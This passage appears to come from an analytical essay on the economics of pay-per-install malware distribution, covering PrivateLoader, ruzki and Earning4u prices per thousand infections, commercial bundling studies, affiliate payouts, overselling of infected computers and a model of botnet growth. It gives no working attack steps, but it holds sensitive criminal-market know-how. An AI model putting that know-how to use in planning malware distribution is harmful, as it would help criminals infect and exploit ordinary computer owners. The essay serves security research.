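PrivateLoader and Smokeloader installed each other. The Hacker News (2022) lists Smokeloader among the programs that PrivateLoader installed on its victims' computers. Adding the two botnets' infections together would probably count some computers twice.

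By the end of 2023, PrivateLoader was also downloading a copy of itself along with its clients' programs. Unlike a worm, which spreads to new computers, it puts the copy on a computer that is already infected, so this does not make the botnet bigger.

#### The botnets it supplied

In the year before Tavares wrote, PrivateLoader delivered more than 2,300 different files, mostly infostealers and other loaders. Paying to install an infostealer can be worthwhile even if the buyer never uses the computer again, so many of these installs may not have contributed to any lasting botnet.

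Some did. Paganini (2023), in *Socks5Systemz proxy service delivered via PrivateLoader and Amadey*, reported on a botnet of more than 10,000 devices whose operators rented them out for routing internet traffic. They had infected the devices using PrivateLoader and another loader, Amadey. At its average rate for 2023, PrivateLoader infected that many computers in about three days. A client could evidently build a working business from a small fraction of a large provider's output. (The botnet had been active since at least 2016, long before the first public reports of PrivateLoader, so its operators must have had other sources earlier on.)

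PrivateLoader was also one of several loaders that spread the Glupteba botnet in 2023. Unit 42 traced a campaign that began with fake installers for pirated software and passed through PrivateLoader, Smokeloader and the infostealer RedLine, among others, before delivering Glupteba. With that many steps, it is difficult to say which participant caused the infection.

#### After 2024

Public infection counts for PrivateLoader seem to stop in early 2024, and it is unclear whether the service was still operating in 2025 or 2026. Some of its clients seem to have found other suppliers. PrivateLoader had once delivered both GCleaner and Socks5Systemz, the two programs that Dudas found in the June 2026 infection from CL-CRI-1171. This does not mean that CL-CRI-1171 replaced PrivateLoader, since clients often use several providers at once.

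Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) describes the loader business as volatile and mentions new families such as CastleLoader. But a new loader is not necessarily a new pay-per-install service, because a criminal who rents a loader may still have to find the victims, which a pay-per-install service does for its clients.

It can be hard to tell whether a loader is being offered as a service, as with PavinLoader. Orini (2026), in *Tracking PavinLoader across ClickFix and fake download campaigns*, found it behind fake CAPTCHA pages, malicious games and fake software downloads. This variety suggested that someone was offering it to other criminals as a service. Orini also found templates with instructions such as "EDIT HERE", which fit that idea, but did not find a sales channel.

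The comparison with FireEye's list does not appear to have a recent equivalent. The reports from 2026 show that the trade continues, but they can't be used to estimate what share of current malware it delivers.

### Commercial bundling

Commercial pay-per-install is easier to measure, because browsers and antivirus products can record its results on millions of ordinary computers. Thomas and colleagues used three kinds of evidence, each of which counts something different.

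The researchers first milked four networks (Amonetize, InstallMonetizer, OpenCandy and Outbrowse) every hour for a year, posing as a Windows 7 computer in the United States. They collected 446,852 offers for 1,211 distinct products. Most of the offers were repeats, as with the million downloads of 2010–11. Five software families appeared every day of the year, including Wajam, which inserts advertisements into the web pages people visit. The researchers had to update each milker at most once during the year, which they took as a sign that the networks faced little outside pressure compared with malware distributors.

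The number of distributors was also modest. The installers for the four networks contained 2,518 affiliate numbers, some of which probably belonged to people who worked with more than one network.

The researchers also looked at warnings from Safe Browsing, Google's service that protects Chrome and Firefox users from harmful sites and files. In an average week between June 2015 and early January 2016, it displayed 35 million warnings about downloads connected with commercial pay-per-install and 28 million full-page warnings about websites that distributed them. For malware, it displayed 13.5 million download warnings and 9 million full-page warnings.

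The study's figure of more than 60 million download attempts a week, almost three times as many as for malware, comes from these warnings. It covers the whole commercial trade, not only the four networks. It counts warnings rather than installations, and one person may see several warnings while looking for a single program. For the four networks alone, the researchers counted 3.5 million downloads in an average week. They considered this a lower bound because they could recognize only the installers that Google had already collected.

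The Chrome Cleanup Tool, which people could run to remove unwanted software, found tens of millions of installations of such software over the year. Of the 15 most common families, 14 were buying installs from at least one of the four networks, and those 14 made up 65 percent of all the installations found.

That is about twice the share for the 12 malware families in 2010, but it has the same weakness, because the tool could identify a program but not how it had arrived. Conduit, which takes over the browser's search settings, was the most common family at 20.9 percent, and some Lenovo computers had come with it already installed. Thomas and colleagues therefore say only that pay-per-install played a substantial part in these installations.

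### Tracing installations to their source

Kotzias and colleagues studied records from January 2013 to July 2014 on 3.9 million computers whose owners had agreed to share data with the security company Symantec. They found at least one potentially unwanted program, such as adware, on 54 percent of these computers.

The count included only programs digitally signed by a known publisher, so the true share among these machines was probably higher. The share among computers in general may differ, since Symantec customers who share their data may not be typical. The most widespread publisher was Perion Network, a pay-per-install service that had bought Conduit's toolbar business. Its software was on about a million of the machines, more than had software from the graphics-card maker NVIDIA.

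The records often also showed which program had installed another, so the researchers could trace installations to their source. They had this information for 40.1 million downloads of unwanted software, and in 28.6 million of them the installing program had a signature that identified its publisher. The 24 pay-per-install services they identified were responsible for 7.3 million of those 28.6 million downloads, or about 26 percent. Another 5.5 million, or 19 percent, came from advertisers that ran their own affiliate programmes, much as TDL-4's creators did.

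Kotzias and colleagues sometimes describe the first figure as over a quarter of all unwanted software. It is 18 percent of all 40.1 million downloads, although some of the unsigned installers may also have belonged to pay-per-install services. They also write that other unwanted software performed 65 percent of the downloads, but their counts (21.2 million out of 28.6 million) work out to 74 percent. Neither discrepancy changes the overall finding that people who had one unwanted program tended to get more through it.

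There is a reasonable estimate of how much unwanted software the market delivers. A similar estimate for malware would be more useful here than any list of families, but the method is hard to apply there because it relies on digital signatures, which most malware lacks.

The 54 percent is also not an estimate for malware. Kotzias and colleagues searched for 70 well-known malware families and found only 5,586 cases in which unwanted software had downloaded one of them. Malware had downloaded unwanted software in about 11,000 cases, or 0.03 percent of the downloads of unwanted software. They concluded that malware and unwanted software were largely distributed separately. They suggested that commercial services avoided malware to protect their reputations and that criminals had cheaper alternatives.

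One large botnet, Sefnit, may be an exception. In August 2013, the number of people using Tor appeared to jump from about 1 million to more than 5 million. According to Trend Micro's *On the Actors Behind MEVADE/SEFNIT*, the new users were bots in Sefnit, which consisted of millions of computers. Both of the 2016 studies mention that iBario, a commercial pay-per-install network, had distributed Sefnit, and Kotzias and colleagues saw it doing so at the end of 2013. Neither study estimates how many of the bots came from iBario. The jump probably happened because existing bots started using Tor, so it does not show how fast the botnet had grown.

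## What does an infected computer cost in different countries?

In early 2010, Earning4u paid its affiliates $180 for every thousand computers they infected in the United States, $110 per thousand in the United Kingdom and $6 per thousand in Asia. That is 18 cents for an American computer and 0.6 cents for an Asian one. Other providers paid or charged different amounts, but their rates for the United States were also the highest or close to it.

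Some providers published what they charged clients, and others published what they paid affiliates. A provider would normally pay affiliates less than it charged clients, because its income came from the difference. Dogma Millions, for example, told its affiliates they would receive 60 to 70 percent of the install price, according to Stevens.

### Advertised prices from 2009 to 2022

Most of the public figures come from the providers' own advertisements. Threatpost, a security news site, reported the payouts of InstallsCash, the service that seems to have become Earning4u. Caballero and colleagues took client prices from the websites of three services in 2011. In 2012, the security company Webroot found an invitation-only network recruiting affiliates in online communities used by criminals. The newest list in the table is from ruzki, the Russian service that used PrivateLoader. The security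 company Sekoia found its rates, and The Hacker News reported them in *PrivateLoader and Ruzki Pay-Per-Install Services*. All prices are per thousand installs.

| Year | Service | Type of price | United States | US price in 2022 dollars | Other places | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | InstallsCash | Affiliate payout | $140 | $190 | UK $110, Italy $60, France $30, Asia $6 | Threatpost |
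| 2010 | Earning4u | Affiliate payout | $180 | $240 | UK $110, Asia $6 | Stevens |
| 2010 | Installs Market | Client price | $100 | $135 | Europe $30, Asia $7 | Stevens |
| 2011 | Three services | Client price | $100–180 | $130–235 | UK $100–180, other Europe $20–160, elsewhere under $10 | Caballero and colleagues |
| 2012 | Invitation-only network | Affiliate payout | $100 | $125 | UK, Germany, Canada and Australia $75, other EU $50 | Webroot |
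| 2015 | Five commercial websites | Affiliate payout | about $1,500 | $1,850 | UK about $800, full range $10–2,090 across 219 regions | Thomas and colleagues |
| 2022 | ruzki | Client price | $1,000 | $1,000 | Europe $300, worldwide mix $70 | The Hacker News |

The conversion to 2022 dollars uses the US consumer price index and rounds to the nearest five dollars.

Stevens gives Installs Market's American price as "$100 per 5 to 20 thousand installs per day". Taken literally, this would make an American computer cost between half a cent and two cents, far less than other services charged. $100 probably bought a thousand installs, and the site could deliver 5 to 20 thousand a day. The site's daily figures for the United States, Europe and Asia add up to between 55,000 and 100,000 installs, which fits the average of about 69,000 a day on its chart.

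The 2015 row describes the commercial trade, in which users nominally agree to the installation. Thomas and colleagues collected these rates every week for a year from websites recruiting affiliates. They sometimes describe the rates as what software developers paid, but developers presumably paid more, because an affiliate receives only part of a developer's bid. Outside North America, Western Europe and Japan, most payouts were between $20 and $100 per thousand. The American rate hardly moved during the year, while European rates fell slightly.

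Adjusted for inflation, the commercial payout for an American install in 2015 was almost 15 times what the invitation-only criminal network had offered three years earlier. Commercial installs came with users who had at least clicked "accept", and developers could make money from those users openly. Criminal affiliates could deliver installs in bulk to computers that were already infected. The price difference fits Kotzias and colleagues' suggestion that malware distributors avoided the commercial networks because they had cheaper alternatives.

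Some later services did not publish their rates. SpaxMedia, which launched in 2022, promised "high rates per install" and said only that they varied by region, according to SpyCloud's *How the Threat Actors at SpaxMedia Distribute Malware Globally*. Intrinsec's *Pakistani freelancers building cracking websites for stealer-delivery* reports that InstallPP, now offline, based its commission on the victim's country and operating system. Pricing by country evidently continued, but ruzki's list is four years old and may be a poor guide to prices in 2026.

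The table is also a poor guide to the price of an infected Android phone. The criminal services in it sold infected Windows computers, and phones may belong to a different market. When SpyCloud analysts clicked SpaxMedia's download buttons on a phone, they generally reached gambling sites or possibly malicious browser apps, while visitors on computers received infostealers.

### Why is an American computer worth more?

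Caballero and colleagues attribute the price differences between countries to how many clients want machines in a region and how many machines are available there. Demand seems to matter more than supply.

A client can sensibly pay no more for a machine than they expect to earn from it. Suppose a client earns $20 from one victim in a hundred and nothing from the others. Each machine is then worth 20 cents on average, or $200 per thousand. Victims in rich countries tend to have more money to steal or spend, and Webroot gave this as the reason the invitation-only network wanted only users in developed countries.

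A victim's country is only a rough guide to their wealth. Intel 471 found that PrivateLoader searched each computer for cryptocurrency wallets and for saved logins to banks, cryptocurrency services and online shops. Its operators could then send a program only to computers with a suitable wallet or login. A client looking for cryptocurrency could, in principle, reach a wallet owner in Brazil and skip an American who had none. It is unclear how often clients used this option or whether they paid extra for it.

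Purchasing power explains the broad pattern but not all of the prices. InstallsCash paid $6 per thousand computers anywhere in Asia, which would have included Japan, although the Japanese are far richer than most people in the region. The commercial websites of 2015, by contrast, had Japan among the countries they paid the most for. InstallsCash also paid twice as much for Italian computers as for French ones, though Italians were not twice as rich as the French.

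Language may explain Japan's low price in 2009. InstallsCash did business in Russian and English, and its clients may have had few schemes that worked on Japanese readers. An advertising company that already operated in Japan would not have had this problem. The price difference between France and Italy is harder to explain, but a single client with an Italian-language scheme could have raised the price in Italy.

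A large supply of infected computers from a country did not always make them cheap. In one week of January 2010, Vietnam supplied more of Installs Market's infections than any other country, and Asian computers were the cheapest on the site. The United States supplied the second most that week, but its computers were the most expensive, presumably because so many clients wanted them.

The commercial trade was similar. Thomas and colleagues found that people in India received the largest share of Google's warnings about bundled software, at 8 percent, followed by people in Brazil, Vietnam and the United States. They found no correlation between the price per install in a country and how common the warnings were there.

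Affiliates apparently focused less on countries where installs fetched high prices than one might expect. Someone who puts a tampered game online has done most of the work before anyone downloads it. An extra victim in India adds almost no work or expense, so even a payout of a few cents is worth having.

### Spam bots and fake antivirus

At Installs Market's prices, $100 would buy a thousand infected computers in the United States or about 14,000 in Asia. The Asian computers are usually the better choice for a spammer. Spammers earn money from the people who receive their messages, who can live anywhere, so the wealth of the computer's owner matters little. An American computer would have to send about 14 times as much spam as an Asian one to justify its price.

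A seller of fake antivirus software earns money only if the owner of an infected computer pays. Suppose the product costs $50 and one American victim in 200 buys it. A thousand American computers then bring in $250, more than the $100 the seller paid for them. In a country where few people can read the English warnings or pay by a method the seller accepts, a thousand computers may bring in nothing, so the seller would lose money even at $7 per thousand.

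The work of setting up sales in Asia may be a bigger obstacle than the poverty of computer owners there. At $7 per thousand, a single $50 sale would pay for about 7,000 infected Asian computers. But to make that sale, the seller might have to translate the product and arrange to take payments in another country. Those costs are the same however cheap the computers are, and a criminal who already makes money from English speakers may not think it worth the trouble.

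The commercial networks distributed a similar product. Thomas and colleagues describe "speedup" programs that displayed alarming messages about a computer's health until its owner removed them or paid a subscription of $30 to $40. One maker, Uniblue, offered its affiliates a 70 percent commission, which would be $21 to $28 at those prices. An affiliate who bought American installs at $1.50 each would have needed to sell a subscription on about one computer in every 14 to 19 to break even.

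That is a lot of people to pay for a program that few of them had looked for. Subscription renewals may have made up the difference, or the affiliates may have paid less than the advertised rate. Where installs cost 2 cents, one sale per thousand computers would have covered the cost, if users there could read the warnings and pay.

The programs that Caballero and colleagues collected in August 2010 mostly follow this pattern. The milkers found the fake antivirus product Securitysuite mainly when they appeared to be in Europe or the United States. The same was true of Ertfor, which FireEye also classed as fake antivirus, and of the adware SmartAdsSolutions.

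The operators of the spam bot Rustock bought infections in both cheap and expensive countries, although an American machine would normally have cost them much more and sent the same spam. They may have paid a flat rate for batches of machines from different countries. They may also have wanted internet addresses in many countries, to make it harder for mail providers to block them all.

Ruzki's worldwide batches would suit a client like this. They cost $70 per thousand computers, compared with $1,000 per thousand for American ones. If more than 7 percent of a worldwide batch had been American, those machines alone would have been worth more than the whole batch at ruzki's own prices. So the batches probably contained few American computers. Bitsight's data on PrivateLoader, which showed more infections in Africa, Asia and South America, is consistent with this.

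### Computers that providers refused

Several services excluded Russian computers. Stevens found that Earning4u refused to pay for infections in Russia or other members of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. Dogma Millions did not accept Russian installs, and Installs Market would not install clients' programs on Russian machines.

The usual explanation for why Earning4u did not pay for infections in Russia is that criminals who live there or in a neighbouring country avoid local victims so as not to attract the local police. This would also explain why Kaspersky found no Russian computers in TDL-4's records. Low value is not a convincing explanation, because Russians were richer on average than people in many of the Asian countries where Earning4u did pay, and a provider run by Russian speakers should have had no trouble with the language.

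Not every provider refused Russian installs. Caballero and colleagues chose their 15 countries using the prices that providers advertised, and Russia was among them, so at least one provider probably had a Russian price. Thomas and colleagues tracked a Russian payout throughout 2015, but it came from a commercial network, which could claim its users' consent and so had less reason to fear the police.

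### Buying in one market and selling in another

In early 2010, Installs Market charged clients $100 per thousand installs on American computers, while Earning4u paid its affiliates $180. Anyone who bought installs from Installs Market and sold them to Earning4u could make up to $80 per thousand without finding victims themselves. The same trade in Asia would have lost $1 per thousand, since Installs Market charged $7 and Earning4u paid $6.

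Earning4u was one of LoaderAdv's names, so prices like these could explain why LoaderAdv's affiliate 701 was buying installs from GoldInstall later that year. GoldInstall's prices may have differed from Installs Market's, so the actual profit could have been larger or smaller than $80.

Earning4u could pay affiliates more than a competitor charged clients because it sold the same computer to several clients but paid the affiliate only once. If Earning4u had given affiliates the same 60 to 70 percent as Dogma Millions, it would have needed between $257 and $300 from its clients for a thousand American computers. That is more than any single client would have paid at the going rate, but two or three together could have covered it.

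Another affiliate, number 515, bought installs in Europe and Brazil from LoaderAdv itself for 20 hours. Caballero and colleagues suspect that LoaderAdv could detect such circular trades and would not credit two affiliates for the same install. If so, this was probably not a reliable way to make money.

These trades are indirect evidence that the advertised price differences between countries were real. An affiliate would gain nothing from buying installs in the United States and Europe unless somebody was paying more for them.

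### What affiliates were really paid

To recruit affiliates, providers have an incentive to advertise high payouts and then pay for fewer installs than the affiliates delivered, which affiliates called "shaving". Advertised payouts are therefore better treated as an upper limit on what affiliates earned per infection. Stevens found that affiliates judged providers mainly on their rates and honesty, and InstallsCash claimed not to shave.

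Even an honest provider pays only for unique installs. One Dogma Millions affiliate recorded 512,784 installs over about a month in the autumn of 2009, but only 34,488 were unique. At Earning4u's rates, the affiliate would have earned about $6,200 for those unique installs if all the computers were in the United States, or about $200 if they were all in Asia.

Records of actual payments are rare. The best-known ones come from a Pakistan-based network that Karthick M, Kundu and Ravi (2025) describe in *The Anatomy of an Attack*, written for the security company CloudSEK. The network's operators had infected their own computers with an infostealer, which took data including their administrator passwords and payment histories.

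The network consisted of two pay-per-install services. InstallBank had been active since 2018 and was offline by August 2025. SpaxMedia started in 2022 and relaunched as Installstera in early 2025. Over the years, 5,239 affiliates had registered. Affiliates lured people with pirated copies of programs such as Adobe After Effects.

News reports on the investigation give figures of 1.88 million installs and $4.67 million in revenue, which seem to belong together. If they do, the network earned about $2.48 per install, or $2,480 per thousand. That would be more than twice what ruzki charged for American computers, even though the network's victims were spread around the world.

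The division is almost certainly wrong, because the two numbers cover different periods. According to Digital Terminal's *CloudSEK Uncovers $4.67M Malware Network Targeting Millions Worldwide*, the network paid its affiliates $130,560.53 between May and October 2020, at an average of $0.0693 per install. At that average, the payments would cover 1.88 million installs, the same number as in the headlines. The $4.67 million is an estimate of the network's lifetime revenue.

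The install count may cover so short a period because the network changed what it recorded. TechRadar's *Pakistani-based malware empire 'punished' software pirates with infostealers* reports that the network tracked installs in 2020 but downloads in later years. The install count would then leave out later infections, although lifetime revenue would still include the money from them.

The payout also makes a price of $2.48 implausible. If the network had collected $2.48 per install and paid affiliates 7 cents, their share would have been less than 3 percent. Dogma Millions offered at least 60 percent, and affiliates could work for several providers at once, so thousands of them are unlikely to have accepted so little.

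#### Whose revenue was it?

ITPro's *Warning issued as new Pakistan-based malware group hits millions globally* attributes the $4.67 million to the network as a whole, so it is not what the affiliates earned. The figure is an estimate and does not appear to come directly from a record of client payments. CloudSEK thought the true figure was probably higher because some payments never entered the accounts.

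The amount is plausible as the lifetime income of the people who ran the two services. If they passed on 60 to 70 percent of what clients paid, as Dogma Millions did, payouts of $130,560 in six months would mean they took in roughly $190,000 to $220,000. At that rate, InstallBank would bring in between $2.6 million and $3 million over seven years, not counting SpaxMedia.

However, the $4.67 million may include money from selling stolen data. CloudSEK also estimated that the network might have had more than 10 million victims, based on an average resale price of $0.47 for the data stolen from one computer, and $4.67 million divided by $0.47 is 9.9 million. If CloudSEK made its estimate this way, it was treating the revenue as money from selling stolen data, which would normally go to whoever operated the infostealer. The $4.67 million would then reflect, at least in part, what the infections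 were worth to a client rather than what a client paid for them.

The payout of 7 cents is much more useful as evidence about price, because it comes from a ledger of payments to affiliates that the operators kept for their own use rather than to advertise. At $69 per thousand, it falls between the rates that criminal services had advertised for Asia and for the United States, as expected for an average across victims in many countries. The advertised rates were apparently not wildly exaggerated, at least in general.

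However, a single average can't confirm the differences between countries. It is also unclear what the affiliates were installing in 2020. CloudSEK associates the network with the infostealers Lumma, Meta and AMOS, none of which was on sale before 2022, so the computers in the 2020 ledger must have received something else.

The money was very unevenly distributed, with the top affiliates receiving over 45 percent of it. If all 5,239 registered affiliates had shared the six months of payouts equally, each would have received about $25, but many had probably given up by then or had not yet joined. Two thirds of the payments went through Payoneer, an ordinary payment company, and most of the rest were in Bitcoin.

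### Have infections become more expensive?

Installs Market charged $100 for American installs in 2010, or about $135 in 2022 dollars, since US consumer prices rose by about a third over that period. Ruzki charged $1,000 in 2022. After inflation, that is more than seven times Installs Market's price and more than four times the highest client price that Caballero and colleagues found in 2011.

The price of a European computer rose by about as much, from $30 at Installs Market (about $40 in 2022 dollars) to $300 at ruzki. At both services, an American computer cost 3.3 times as much as a European one.

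A real price increase would not be surprising. Cryptocurrency wallets hardly existed in 2010, but by 2022 a victim might have one, along with saved passwords for dozens of online accounts. Windows and the major browsers had also become harder to attack, which may have made victims more expensive to find. But ruzki is only one provider, and clients may have negotiated discounts or bought from someone cheaper.

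The payouts to affiliates do not show a similar increase. In 2022 dollars, the criminal services offered about $190 for American computers in 2009, $240 in 2010 and $125 in 2012. InstallBank's average for all countries in 2020 comes to about $78, but we don't know how many of its victims were American, so we can't tell whether an affiliate was earning more for an American computer than ten years earlier.

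## What does the buyer actually get?

In early 2010, Installs Market charged ten cents for one install on an American computer. The provider ran the client's program on the computer but did not hand over the computer itself, and could keep selling access to it to other people.

The terms of a typical order, as Intel 471 lists them, do not specify how long an infection should last or who else may use the computer. The provider can also keep its own access to the computer. PrivateLoader, for example, left behind a component that ran every hour and could download the loader again.

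Caballero and colleagues saw providers install several clients' programs on one computer, and never saw a provider try to reserve a computer for one client. A provider would have struggled to guarantee exclusive use, because it generally can't know what other malware a computer already has, including a rival's loader. A client would also find exclusivity very hard to check. Its program can report that it is running and might recognize some other malware on the computer, but it can't detect what the provider will install later.

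Some buyers still paid for exclusivity. In *The Underground Economy of Spam*, Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues studied 16 servers used by operators of the spam botnet Cutwail, along with a copy of Spamdot.biz, a private forum for spammers. They found that the price of an install on the forum depended heavily on whether the buyer's malware would be the only one on the computer. Buyers must have relied largely on the seller's word about exclusivity.

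### Sharing a computer with strangers

Caballero and colleagues produced the best-known record of a machine crowded with malware by running a single LoaderAdv loader for less than ten minutes. They allowed only web traffic and contact with command servers, limited the speed of that traffic, and had someone watch in case they needed to stop the loader. They drew the result as a "download tree", in which each program branches into the programs it installed.

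Even the simplified tree has ten programs below the first loader. They include Zbot, which steals private data, and two competing spam operations, Rustock and Pushdo (which usually installs Cutwail). There are also more loaders from both LoaderAdv and GoldInstall. A LoaderAdv client with a program on that machine would have shared it with another service's clients as well.

More recent infections can involve just as many malicious programs. Virus Bulletin's *CrackedCantil*, slides from a 2024 conference talk, describes one that began with pirated software and involved two loaders, five programs classed as infostealers, a proxy bot, cryptocurrency miners and the ransomware STOP. Intel 471 says "tens to hundreds" of malicious programs can accumulate on a victim's machine.

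How much it matters that a computer is shared with other malware depends on what the buyer wants. Five infostealers can all copy the same passwords, but once one thief has emptied an account, nothing is left for the other four. Cryptocurrency miners have to share the processor. Two spam bots send from the same internet address, so mail servers that block one will probably block the other.

The seller may be a competitor too. One of the five infostealers in the 2024 infection was RisePro, which Intel 471 attributes to the developers of PrivateLoader. If those developers also helped run the service, they could charge a client for access to a victim and take the victim's data for themselves.

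Some loaders, however, usually download only one file. In *Shedding Light on the Targeted Victim Profiles of Malicious Downloaders*, Labrèche, Mariconti and Stringhini (2022) ran two loader families, Banload and Tovkater, 151,189 times over a year from February 2018. The loader downloaded something in 18,975 of these runs. About 98 percent of those runs fetched a single file, while 258 fetched two and 163 fetched three.

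Each run lasted 15 minutes, which is longer than LoaderAdv needed, so a lack of time doesn't explain the difference. The choice of loaders might explain it. The researchers started with eight families but had both enough samples and a working command server for only these two. They inferred from the variety of malware the two delivered that both belonged to pay-per-install operations. Real victims might also have received more programs on later days. The 2011 tree came from a single run, so it is better evidence of how many programs a machine can receive than of the typical number.

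### Selling one install four times

Crowding several clients' malware onto one computer also lets the provider charge each client less than it pays for the infection. If a provider pays an affiliate $0.18 for infecting an American computer and charges each client $0.10 to use it, it loses $0.08 with one client. With four, it takes in $0.40 and keeps $0.22 after paying the affiliate, before other costs such as servers.

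Caballero and colleagues call this overselling. In this example, the provider starts making a profit with the second client, and each later client adds almost ten cents.

Overselling, or selling the same machine to several clients, does not necessarily cheat a client who ordered an install and got one. The low price partly reflects the sharing, since a provider that sold each machine to only one client would have to charge more to earn the same amount. Overselling becomes fraud if the provider charges extra for an exclusive machine and then sells it again.

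### Buying installs to sell them again

At those prices, an affiliate could make 8 cents by buying an install from one service and selling it to another, as LoaderAdv's affiliate 701 apparently did with installs from GoldInstall.

Besides LoaderAdv's affiliate 515, Caballero and colleagues found two GoldInstall affiliates, "0625" and "gol", who bought installs from the same service they sold them to. This seems harder to sustain. The provider has already paid 18 cents to whoever first infected the computer. If it sells an install to a second affiliate for 10 cents and then credits that affiliate with another 18, it loses 8 cents. It therefore has a good reason to check whether its loader is already on the machine.

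The strangest case was a GoldInstall affiliate called "e4u", who bought installs from both GoldInstall and LoaderAdv. The name probably stood for Earning4u, LoaderAdv's brand at the time. E4u may have been an ordinary affiliate looking for price differences, or the people behind LoaderAdv.

The researchers inferred all of this from the loaders, since they could not see any payments. The Smokeloader case provides more direct evidence of resale. When European police questioned customers of that botnet in 2025, several admitted reselling its services at a markup, according to TechRadar's *Operation Endgame follow-up leads to detentions across Smoakloader ecosystem*. Providers also buy from each other openly. Intel 471 gives the example of GCleaner, a pay-per-install service that used PrivateLoader to deliver its own loader. *Don't be a PUP-pet*, a 2024 talk by Lenz and Wyke, also covered how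 the networks then active distributed one another.

A client at the end of such a chain may not know that the first provider's clients are already using the machine.

### Who counts the installs?

Affiliates fear that the provider will record too few installs, and clients fear being charged for too many. In both cases, the provider's own loader does most of the counting.

Affiliates' complaints about "shaving" are hard to prove or disprove. The Dogma Millions account that Stevens reproduced showed 512,784 installs, of which only 34,488, about one in 15, were unique. The rest may have been genuine repeats, for example because people ran the same file several times. But if the provider had also removed a tenth of the unique installs, the page would have shown about 31,000, and the affiliate would have had no obvious way to tell. At Earning4u's American rate, those missing installs would have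 been worth about $620.

Payment rules can cost affiliates money even when the provider counts installs honestly. Earning4u paid only in blocks of a thousand installs, so an affiliate who gave up after 900 presumably got nothing. Affiliates relied mainly on providers' reputations for protection, and used a forum to compare which ones paid reliably.

At least some services let clients track their orders. Ruzki gave each client a web address showing statistics for their campaign. The Hacker News reported that the security company Sekoia found these addresses overlapped with PrivateLoader's command servers, so clients were seeing the seller's own figures.

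Clients can count installs independently if their program contacts a server they control. Cutwail's operators, for example, probably bought many of their bots. Only one of the servers that Stone-Gross and colleagues examined ran both Cutwail and Pushdo, which suggested to them that most operators were paying others per install. Cutwail's servers kept detailed statistics on every infected machine, including how much spam it sent and whether it was on a blacklist, so an operator could easily have noticed a batch of bots that never appeared or didn't work.

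Even these records did not give a reliable number of computers. A bot could connect to several servers and get a different identifier from each, and some bots got a new one every time they connected, possibly because of a bug, so the researchers had to count internet addresses instead. They found about 121,000 online on an average day and more than 2.5 million over the whole period. The larger figure probably includes many computers more than once, because home internet addresses change. With counts this uncertain, a client and a provider could honestly disagree about how many computers an order had infected.

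Forums offered some help with disputes. Intel 471 notes that forums advertising pay-per-install services also provided escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the deal is complete. The forum Spamdot.biz admitted only people recommended by existing members, and its moderators banned cheats. Spammers who wanted to rent a botnet usually got a free trial first, and a client buying installs could test a provider with a small first order. There seems to be no public data on how often providers delivered fewer installs than they sold.

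### Each new program puts the others at risk

Caballero and colleagues see a basic conflict of interest in the market, because whoever sells access to a computer earns more with each program added, but each added program also makes the owner more likely to clean the machine.

Suppose each installed program has a 5 percent chance of alerting the computer's owner in a given month, independently of the others. The chance that the owner notices nothing that month is 95 percent with one program and about 60 percent with ten. The provider collects the tenth client's payment, but the nine earlier clients bear most of the added risk.

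If the owner cleans the computer, the provider can't sell that machine again, so it has a reason to turn away the most conspicuous programs. Intel 471 found that pay-per-install services advised clients against deploying ransomware, which reveals the infection by demanding money. PrivateLoader still delivered two kinds of ransomware, LockBit and STOP.

The 5 percent is only an illustration, and nobody appears to have measured how much each extra program shortens an infection. Owners who notice something wrong may not act on it. The *CrackedCantil* slides suggest that people who infected their computers with pirated software are less likely to seek help because they were breaking the law.

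### How long does a bought infection last?

No published study seems to have measured how long a client's program keeps running after the client buys an infection. That would require knowing when the client bought each infection and when the program stopped running, and researchers have rarely had both dates.

The closest thing to direct testimony comes from Spamdot.biz, where spammers reported that botnets sometimes lost half their bots in a day. At that rate, fewer than 10 of every 1,000 bots would remain after a week. This is a poor estimate of the normal rate of loss, because the spammers were describing bad days and were talking about keeping enough bots online. A computer switched off for the weekend is offline but still infected.

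Stone-Gross and colleagues also give an "average lifespan" of between 8 and 168 days for nine groups that used Cutwail. This probably refers to how long each group's operation ran, rather than how long a bot lasted. One group with a lifespan of eight days sent about 60 billion messages. That is 7.5 billion a day, which is consistent with the researchers' statement elsewhere that the group sent more than 7 billion a day.

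Researchers have better measurements of infection lifetimes for botnets that spread themselves. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023) studies Hajime and Mozi, which infect internet-connected devices such as routers, and measures the time between the first and last sighting of each bot's identifier. Both botnets change the identifier when a device restarts, and Mozi can reinfect most devices after a restart, so one long infection may look like several short ones. Lifetimes also differed between the two botnets, perhaps because they affected different networks and devices. Neither botnet's lifetimes reliably indicate how long a Windows computer bought from a provider stays infected.

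For some clients, an infected computer loses much of its value while the malware is still running. Cutwail's bots regularly checked whether they were on spam blacklists, and about 46 percent were on at least one within three hours of coming online, 75 percent after six hours, and 90 percent after about 18 hours. The program could keep running for months after that, but mail servers would be much more likely to reject its messages. This is why bots that were not yet on a blacklist sold for more on Spamdot.biz. Blacklisting matters less to clients who install infostealers, since they may need the computer only once.

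## When can a botnet pay for its own growth?

A botnet can pay for its own growth if the average machine earns enough to buy more than one new machine before the operator loses it. This depends on the income per machine, the price of an install, how long infections last and how much of the income the operator spends on growth.

Epidemiologists judge whether an outbreak will grow by its reproduction number, the average number of new infections that one infection produces before it ends. The outbreak grows if this number is above one and dies out if it is below one. The same test works for worms and for bought infections, but the number has to be calculated differently.

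### Growth by contact

A common equation for the spread of a worm is

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/K) − μI

Here, I is the number of infected machines, and dI/dt is how fast that number changes, in machines per day. K is the number of vulnerable machines the worm can reach. β is the number of new infections each infected machine would cause per day if all the others were still vulnerable. μ is the daily loss rate, the share of infected machines lost each day, usually because their owners clean or replace them. If μ is 1/30, the average infection lasts 30 days.

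Early in an outbreak, I/K is close to zero. Each infected machine then causes β infections a day for an average of 1/μ days, so the reproduction number is β/μ. With β at 0.1 and a 30-day lifetime, it is 3. As the worm runs out of targets, growth slows, and it stops when I reaches K(1 − μ/β), which in this example is two thirds of the vulnerable machines. (The equation treats a cleaned machine as vulnerable again, which is wrong if the owner has also installed the patch.)

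Slammer's early doubling time of 8.5 seconds corresponds to a β of about 7,000 a day. At that speed, losses hardly mattered.

### Growth by purchase

There does not seem to be a standard equation for a botnet that grows by buying installs, but a simple one is easy to derive. Suppose an operator has N machines, each of which earns a profit of r dollars a day after running costs but before the cost of new installs. The operator reinvests a share s of this profit, which comes to srN dollars a day. At a price of p dollars per install, that buys srN/p machines a day, while the botnet loses μN. The change in size is therefore

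dN/dt = (sr/p − μ)N

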